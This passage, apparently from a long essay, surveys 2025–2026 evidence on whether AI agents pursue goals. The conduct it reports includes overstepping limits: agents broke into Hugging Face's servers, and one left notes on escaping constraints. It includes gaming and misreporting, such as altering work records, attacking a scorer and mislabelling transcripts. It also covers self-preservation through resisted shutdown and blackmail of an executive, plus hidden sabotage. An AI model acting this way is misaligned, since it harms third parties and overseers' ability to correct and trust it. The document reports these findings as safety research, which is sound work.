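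That is closer to Ed Boyden's superintelligence playing video games than to Omohundro's robot, which would have found a use for unlimited cubes. But a file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and easily bored, and a program told the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file but kept the program. Some agents rested between activities by answering each prompt with a single full stop. Without further prompts, those agents would presumably have stopped for good.

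No agent in either experiment started on its own, but a very small push was enough, and the agents then chose projects their owners might never have thought of. These projects can also make an agent more capable. Agents that had spent thirty hours on the island generally did better than new ones at later tasks, such as building a tall tower, even though nobody had set them those tasks before.

### Will they let people switch them off?

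In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, began testing whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine they were running on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had. The Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

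This closely resembles the robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, but researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models simply had two instructions and didn't know which came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often treated the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle. When the researchers told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied at once in 84% of runs. When they added that this took priority over everything else, and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs.

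They then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and it still complied every time. It did the same when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers. A one-week project published by the training organisation BlueDot repeated part of this with another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

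A model that never resists in a test may still resist occasionally. If it resists with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 100 this is about 5%, so BlueDot's result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. DeepMind's 1,000 runs lower the highest compatible rate to about 0.3%, for the model and wording tested.

Palisade later tested thirteen models and got more mixed results, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises. With no instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Chin adds that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never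 run again, and that Palisade also saw some resistance in a robot.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude much about catastrophe from this:

- Nothing harmful depended on whether the model shut down.
- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model.
- Clearer instructions removed resistance in the models that DeepMind tested.

He is right about catastrophe, but the DeepMind result is still interesting. A model that resists while it has work to do and complies once the work is finished behaves just as the coffee robot would. It shows no sign of valuing its own existence as a final goal, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require that. The experiments also show that present models give weight to instructions, which usually outweigh the task when people state them clearly. This is reassuring as long as somebody thinks of the instruction beforehand.

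### Shutdown tests on 2026 models

A model might behave well in Palisade's test only because its training data included descriptions of the test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by turning any record of an agent at work into a test. The researchers cut the record off at some point, add a request to stop, and see how a model responds. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, six wordings of the request, ten points in each record, and 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. Elliott Thornley, who had argued that capable agents need not have utility functions, is one of the researchers.

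They also dealt with a problem that earlier tests had ignored. An agent that reads "stop now" can't tell whether its operator wrote this or a stranger planted it in a file, and it should ignore a stranger's request. So they gave each agent a way to check the request's digital signature.

With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two collections of programming tasks, and in 1.4% of tests on real developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never went above 0.3% in any of the three. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests with no way to check, and another in which they planted a fake stop request in the agent's data. These are the results for Terminal-Bench, the collection with the most failures:

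| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 goes from one of the worst models to the best when it can check who is asking. Much of what a simpler test would have counted as resistance may be caution about instructions from people the model can't identify. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the second column, but it also obeyed most of the fake instructions.

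In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. These failures made up a little under 1% of all the tests on those sessions. The reason the agents gave most often in these cases was that the task came first. Kimi K3 received a warning that its budget was nearly used up, with an instruction to terminate immediately, and treated it as a reason to finish the repair quickly.

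The wording that caused the least trouble in all three collections said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. If the models had been acting to preserve themselves, this wording should have caused about as much trouble as the others. The pattern fits goal-directed behaviour in the service of the assigned task, as in the DeepMind experiments, because cancelling the task left nothing to finish. The failures were mild, since most agents that didn't stop just carried on working, and in the programming collections nothing they proposed ran.

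Another 2026 result fits this explanation less well. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they had information that other models existed in the scenario. Nobody had asked them to do this, and protecting another model doesn't obviously help finish a task, so the result is relevant to whether models act on their own initiative. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human loyalty from their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or even "something resembling AI solidarity". The first of these needs the least new evidence, since human writing often describes people protecting each other.

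### Would they do harm to get their way?

In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran experiments on OpenAI's o1. Chin reports that when the testers gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that it would soon be replaced, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, and in fewer than 1% without the strong wording. Apollo described these as tests of what o1 could do and didn't claim that it was inclined to do these things.

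The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, which put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut it down that afternoon. Several models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. The Jerusalem Post reported a rate of such misconduct as high as 96% for Claude Opus 4. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made it less common but didn't stop it.

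Critics said that the scenario was contrived, and it was. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately removed the less harmful options and knew of no such case in real use. A real inbox contains thousands of dull messages, while this one contained a threat and evidence of an affair that could be used to counter it. Thrillers often use an affair to set up blackmail, and a language model is trained on many such stories, so it may simply have continued a familiar plot.

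Chin notes that Claude blackmailed much more often when it described the situation as real in its reasoning than when it described it as a test, which is hard to explain if it was only playing along with the testers. However, when Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's public models in 2025, it found none of them "egregiously misaligned", although all showed some concerning behaviour in simulations.

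Anthropic's later attempt to find the cause partly supported the critics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they now think the behaviour arose mostly because safety training had failed to cover it, rather than because training had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from text, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

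If that is right, the model was pursuing survival as part of a role, and the blackmail wasn't evidence that it wishes to survive outside that role. As The Next Web (2026) remarks, though, the harm is the same. An executive who gets the email is no better off because the model was playing a role. The behaviour was also goal-directed. Nobody asked for blackmail, but it served an end that the scenario had suggested, so it showed initiative at least in the borderline sense of the agent that gives itself wider access to the server.

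### What happened when Anthropic trained it away

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios similar to those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct in three tests, one of them the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the answers so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set of examples did as well as their largest collection of scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In these examples, the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the AI never has the chance to misbehave.

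They also trained a model on documents describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The drop is easier to explain if the model had learned to blackmail from stories about AIs that behave badly than if it had a survival instinct.

The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. However, Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. As in CoinRun, a perfect score in situations like those used in training is weak evidence of how a model will behave in different ones.

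### New scenarios in summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures because the old test was no longer informative. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on another model's welfare, and the project leader has overruled the objection. They ran twelve models through this scenario twenty times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 hid its actions once. The other ten models never hid theirs, although most sometimes interfered and told the team.

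Other scenarios produced nearly the opposite failure, in which models showed, if anything, too little initiative to object. When a company founder asked for records of a suspicious payment to himself to be tidied away, DeepSeek V4 altered them in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one. But in some runs, GPT-5.5 first helped the founder, then secretly warned his investors after he had told it to stop.

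Lynch and colleagues advise caution about all these rates. They developed the scenarios by trying many and adjusting them to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find a version in which that model would misbehave. In addition, 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 sabotage runs included a remark that it might be in a test.

Their experiment on labelling is harder to dismiss because it has a proper control. They showed models 18 transcripts in which an AI refuses an order on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the AI had followed its operator's instructions. The right answer was always no. One version of the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to refuse such orders. Another version said the same about transcripts labelled "compliant".

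| Judge | Wrong labels when the truth would train away refusals | Wrong labels when the truth would not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The judges changed their labels when the consequence changed, even though the transcripts and the right answer stayed the same. Reversing which label leads to the outcome tests for a goal, much as the trick lens did with the blue-shooting robot. The judges chose labels according to the outcome, and sometimes said so in their written reasoning. Even with an option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases under the first prompt.

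This is good evidence that the judges pursued a goal nobody had assigned in the task, and so showed initiative. Their behaviour also resembles the goal protection that Omohundro predicted, although some judges wrote about protecting future versions of themselves and others only about keeping AI from helping with harmful requests. The values they acted on came from training, and many people share them. That makes the case more awkward, because a judge that lies for a good cause is still no use as a judge, and its makers had not decided that it should lie.

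The effect was much smaller in other companies' models, whose error rates under the first prompt ran from about 1% to 14%. This doesn't show that those models are more honest, because Lynch and colleagues had picked refusals by a Claude model on subjects that Claude models care about. The other models may behave the same way on other subjects.

### Do the models have stable preferences?

A judge that protects refusals must in some sense prefer a world with more of them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, tried in 2025 to measure such preferences directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many times over, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their model treats the value of an outcome as slightly random, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that

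P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If A averages 1 and B averages 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the distance is 1 and the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and larger models had fewer circular preferences of the Memphis, New York and Chicago kind. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, including some that nobody would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that a life in one country was worth several in another.

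Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell doubted that such surveys measure anything in the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they tested whether models' apparent cultural preferences stayed the same when questions were asked differently. They found that answers varied greatly with the format, that preferences on some subjects poorly predicted preferences on others, and that attempts to steer the models had erratic effects.

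The two results can both be true. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time in one layout and 40% of the time in another. A utility function may fit its choices very well within each layout, but no single function fits both. Whether that matters depends on how much the model's situations vary, and an agent that pursues an outcome in the real world will encounter it in many different layouts.

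Forcing a choice also hides the possibility, raised by Thornley, that an agent has no preference between two options. A person who must choose between law and art will name one, and the recorded answer will look like a preference. Adding Thornley's small bonus to one option would be a good test. If the agent still chooses each option about half the time, it has no settled preference.

*Utility Engineering* is weak evidence about goal-directed behaviour because it relies on answers to questions, and people's survey answers often differ from what they do. Brown and Young's mazes and the labelling experiment have the advantage of showing preferences through behaviour. *Utility Engineering* also provides no evidence about whether the outcomes matter to the model.

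### A wrong goal, or a hot mess?

Writers who fear a takeover usually imagine a machine that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether failures really look like that or more like confusion. They borrowed a standard way of splitting up errors:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the target, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. Suppose a shop wants 100 cartons of milk, and its agent orders 130 every time. The bias is 30, the variance is 0, and the agent seems to be aiming at the wrong number. If it orders 70, then 100, then 130, the bias is 0, the variance is 600, and it seems to be aiming at the right number and missing. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

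Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more consistent, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

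This is a useful corrective to the picture of a flawless maximiser, but incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, an agent with a squared bias of 900 and a variance of 600 has an incoherence of 40%. A better agent, with a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 200, has an incoherence of 67%, although its total error is a fifth as large. Its bias would remain even if its makers eliminated the variance.

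The measure also depends on what one counts as an attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro used several different methods of sabotage across runs, but in 19 runs out of 20 the experiment failed to go ahead as planned. Anyone who looked only at the actions would miss this consistency, as Dennett's Martians did with the stockbroker. One would expect a system with a goal to reach similar results by varied methods.

Researchers found that scenario by looking for misbehavior, however, and most of the models' everyday errors are probably incoherent. Both descriptions may apply to the same system at different times.

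### How hard do they try?

If the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, it would help to measure it separately from skill. A model that fails to build a tall tower may be a bad builder or may not be trying very hard. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere separate the two by first testing the skills that a task requires, such as measuring blocks and making a plan. From these they work out how well the model *could* do on the whole task, and then compare this with what it does. In simplified form:

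goal-directedness = (actual score − score by chance) / (score its skills allow − score by chance)

For example, if random choices would produce a tower of 10 centimetres, the model's skills would allow one of 20, and the model builds one of 16, it scores (16 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.6.

Most of the tested models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below the maximum. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference. The scores suggest that these models used less than their full ability on the goals people gave them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that will stop at nothing. But the models may have tried as hard as they could and been bad at combining skills they had separately, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures only how well a model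 pursues an assigned goal, so a low score might reflect low effort or the pursuit of a different goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in grid worlds where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. The agent handled this instrumental goal well, but it did slightly worse when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless and the task easier. They suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress, and that this habit competed with its instructions. Like the maze agents' preference for crosses, this was a preference nobody had asked for, and it was harmless in a grid.

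### The lesson from the chimpanzees

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thought in 2025 that research on AI "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that people don't share, was repeating an old mistake. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have been naming the water and then the bird, rather than inventing a word for the swan. When Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs were copies of what his teachers had just signed.

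Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the study of scheming: striking anecdotes, missing controls, vague theories, and words that assume a human motive. This criticism fits some of the evidence in this section very well. A single transcript of a blackmailing model is an anecdote, however alarming, and "survival behaviour" is a poor name for behaviour that helps a model finish a maths test. DeepMind's researchers checked whether something simpler in the surroundings would explain the result of Palisade's experiment, roughly as Terrace had done with Nim.

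The comparison with ape-language research fits the better experiments less well. The labelling study held the transcripts fixed and reversed the consequence, and *ShutdownMod* compared the same models with and without a way to check who was asking. The ape researchers lacked such controls. The comparison also misses a reason to worry. If Nim was only copying his teachers, he had no language and there was nothing more to explain. A model that copies a blackmailer from a novel may also have no motive of its own, but it can still send the threat if it has access to a real email account.

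## 2026: agents that exceeded their orders, and AI that helps build AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was meant to measure how well the models could attack software, not to study their goals. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that the agents had probably attacked a real company.

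Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described what the agents had written to one another and in their own reasoning. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

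### What OpenAI asked for

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was instructed to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

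An agent could have replied that its task was impossible, but OpenAI's models rarely gave up. The company had trained one of them to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents. Wijk and colleagues call this model HPIM (highly persistent internal model). HPIM, which OpenAI never meant to release, ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would show everything the models could do.

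An "agent" here is one run of a model with its own task. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* cautions that a figure like "1,200 agents" may suggest 1,200 different AI systems. Nearly all of these agents were runs of the same model, so their agreement partly reflected habits they shared from training.

### A check that did not exist

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there. Its first message was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

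Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task in the test. OpenAI's scorer would have passed them if they had submitted it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI had not included it in the scorer.

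The agents called another agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag through the shortcut, because they thought the record would expose it. Some agents tried to replace their target with an easier one, and others tried to alter their records or interfere with the scoring. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other agents taking the test, which might show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the message board for at least four hours.

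Drexler had argued that practical tasks are limited in scope, and this one was, since each agent needed only a single flag. But after getting their flags, the agents kept questioning whether the flags would count, which made the task open-ended. Bostrom's imaginary machine similarly makes its 32 paperclips and then can't stop checking them.

### Doing the task, or passing the test

An early account in Fortune (2026) said that the models were just trying to complete a task by getting the answers to the test, and might not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive. They had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest and list the reasons each agent gave, and most agents gave several.

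| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The result is still plausible, because an agent that already has the flag has little need to look for solutions.

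OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the test, while its shorter summary calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions are right, because an agent could pass the test without doing the task. The task was to show that a particular flaw let an attacker in. An agent that secretly swapped the target for an easier one could have scored well without showing anything about the flaw.

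This is the same problem as the coin at the end of the level. An agent whose goal is to do the task and one whose goal is to get a passing result behave alike as long as the task can be done properly. The impossible tasks couldn't be, and the agents went after the passing result. So it isn't quite accurate to say that they pursued an assigned task too far, as Wiener's bottle factory did when it kept making the bottles its owner had asked for.

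OpenAI looked for the source of this behaviour in the model's training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for that. The agent searched its surroundings until it found a way to take control of the machine and change the time, and was also rewarded. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so it is unsurprising that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

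In that sense, nobody gave the agents this goal. No prompt told them to pass by any means, and OpenAI was trying to stamp out cheating, but they learned the goal gradually as training rewarded their successes. OpenAI drew these conclusions about its own training after the event. Nobody independent has confirmed them, because the outside investigators had agreed not to study how the behaviour arose.

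The agents understood what people wanted. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Yudkowsky had thought that Loosemore's nanny could likewise know exactly what its programmers meant without acting on it. The agents' behavior also shows why GPT-4o's sensible answer to Thorstad about curing cancer was weak evidence of what such a model would do.

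Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a third vetoed the email as deceptive. This third agent was also the one that found a way into Hugging Face's servers. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered warning a human, and none that did.

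After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its normal instructions and software would have helped, and found that they could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems it wasn't authorized to access. This fits the shutdown experiments, in which a clear instruction usually outweighed the task. But the ExploitGym agents also had a clear instruction about which flaw to use, and they put enormous effort into getting round it. This may be because their instruction came with a threat of failure. An agent trying to pass can read "you will fail if you do this" as information about the scorer, and the obvious response is to fool the scorer.

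### Agents that gave up their own chance

A goal of passing their own tests can't explain everything these agents did. Some research on the message board needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests. Other agents recruited the volunteers, preferably ones that were poisoned or had little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer had a very large budget of work remaining and hesitated to give it up, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

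Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing. An experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. If the agent counts only its own pass, the experiment loses it 0.02 expected passes, so it should refuse. If it counts everyone's passes equally, the experiment adds 200 × 0.01 − 0.02 = 1.98 expected passes, so it should agree. The agent's decision is therefore evidence about which goal it has.

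Several agents agreed, and some wrote that they were doing it for their "peers" or for the "collective". Others put themselves first. The agent that had invented one of these experiments set it up in its own run, judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit, and removed it minutes before submitting its work.

Nobody had asked the agents to help one another, and OpenAI had meant them to work alone, so their cooperation is the incident's best evidence of initiative. But it has more ordinary explanations than solidarity. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams when they had a tool for it, and thinks the habit spread to situations where they didn't. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. An agent that gave in to another's repeated requests to join in may therefore have been obeying the wrong party.

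The volunteers also behaved unlike machines with a survival instinct. They ended their own runs, and their peers urged them to, whereas the models in the University of California study had acted to keep other models running. The volunteers' behaviour fits Bostrom's view that software would care more about its goal than about any one copy of itself. These agents passed on their notes when their time was running out, and one handed its whole project to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget.

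The agents also collected resources much as Omohundro had predicted. Two-thirds of those in the table showed a general interest in credentials and shared infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. Gallow had objected that something useful may not be worth pursuing if an agent has better things to do. But an agent with an impossible task and several days to work on it has nothing better to do. It also suffers none of the resulting harm, which in this case fell on Hugging Face.

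### The operator who did not know

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time in those months, and had several reasons to. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. More notes followed, and they soon became an earlier message board. An internal team saw some of this at the end of the month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared store in the same way, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

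In early July the agents used the store so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company replaced the store with a clean copy, which erased every message. Tests resumed on 7 July. A new message board appeared the following day, and agents that had never seen the old one were soon using it, because the tendency to write messages was in the model and wiping the board had not removed it.

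OpenAI had a working off switch, but the managers responsible for security didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The company was like Wiener's patient, who can move but cannot feel where his legs are. It learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from the public announcement on 16 July, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's own staff connected the break-in to its agents.

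Premise 5, that people cannot correct the systems, requires more than this. A commenter on the blog of Boudry, who had compared AI systems to domestic animals, argues that the attacking agents did not care about their own existence apart from the task. The commenter says there is no evidence that they resisted shutdown, and that the attack ended once Hugging Face's security team intervened. The records mostly support this. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one decided to wait for the service to recover and another reported to the board that its password no longer worked.

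But nobody asked these agents to stop, so they had little opportunity to refuse. Many of them, including the leading organisers of the attack, had ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't discover. Shutting down individual agents also achieved less than one might expect, because the project could continue without any of them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to take control of the store again.

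On 25 July 2026, OpenAI stopped all training and use of HPIM and the models derived from it, and no agent prevented this. People could correct the system once they noticed what it was doing, but noticing took them more than two months from the first note.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a more worrying Reuters report, in which unnamed sources said an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish any link between the notes and the Hugging Face attack. If the story is accurate, its significance depends on why the agent wrote the notes. It might have valued freedom for its own sake, or the constraints might have been in the way of a task, as happened with the ExploitGym agents.

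### "Civilizations" and blunders

The incident revived the debate about whether machines want anything. Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* recounts how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as a drama of three successive agent "civilizations". Critics accused him of treating software as people. He replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" when the behaviour was hard to understand without them. Dennett defended the intentional stance in much the same way in 1971.

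The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects that a word like "civilization" leads readers to imagine motives, and even a society, before anyone has shown that they exist. It adds that calling agents "rogue" makes people forget the company's failure. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues more sharply that OpenAI benefits from the idea that its models have autonomy or intent, because the idea lets it escape blame and makes its products look powerful. She thinks basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident.

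Khlaaf is probably right about the engineering, given how many warnings OpenAI had. But the agents may still have had goals, even if OpenAI is to blame for failing to contain them. Engineers need to know which kind of failure they are guarding against, because a program that looks for ways around obstacles will eventually find the one gap in its safeguards, while one that fails at random seldom will.

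The Blue-Minimizing Robot suggested telling the two apart by blocking the usual route and seeing what happens. ExploitGym did this by accident when it set impossible tasks. Alexander's robot would have kept firing at the hologram, but these agents dropped each route that failed, reported the failure to the other agents, and tried another. They had goals in the behavioural sense, so Patel was entitled to describe them in those terms. Calling them a "civilization" is harder to defend, because it adds no predictions to "many copies of one model sharing notes".

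Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, sees no malicious intentions, only agents taking actions that improved their score in a system that scored and monitored them badly. That describes their training well but fits the attack less well, because the agents never found a general way past the scorer that week and could have passed without attacking. By then they were acting on a false belief about the scorer. The attack came from that belief combined with a steady aim, not from the reward they were actually due to receive.

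None of this shows that anything mattered to the agents. Their reasoning is full of emotional language (one wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board), but this is weak evidence because the models were trained on human writing. One of the investigators said on the forum LessWrong that excitement seemed common, though they had mostly looked at moments of success and had not studied emotional language systematically.

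### Asking the machine what the machine did

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long. If the average was 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

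AI systems did most of the labour in this AI research, so it is a small piece of evidence about the other half of the Singularity argument, in which machines help to build and study machines. The investigators say that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without these systems, but that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to point out what was important.

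Checking is now the slowest step. On the same assumptions, one person would have needed about eight months to read one-hundredth of those records. This is another case of Thorstad's bottleneck. Machines can make the reading thousands of times faster, but the project can move only as fast as someone can decide what to believe.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarize the agents' actions, although it had taken part in the attack itself. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it described one plainly deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading. When they asked a second agent to review the summary, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, since the culprit had obtained the approval of the other agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues caught no agent lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

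Good said we would benefit from an ultraintelligent machine only if it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. GPT-5.6 Sol is far from ultraintelligent, yet people already had trouble judging its answers on a question of this kind. Using another company's model would have been a sensible precaution. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked whether OpenAI had allowed that.

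Other readers there complained about the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed a list of seven questions. It could remove confidential material from the report, and the investigators could not run HPIM, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers. One reader wanted the access and editorial independence that official accident investigators have. These terms limit what the report can establish, especially about what the agents might have done in other circumstances. However, the report contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators say the company let them return twice and gave them more data when they asked.

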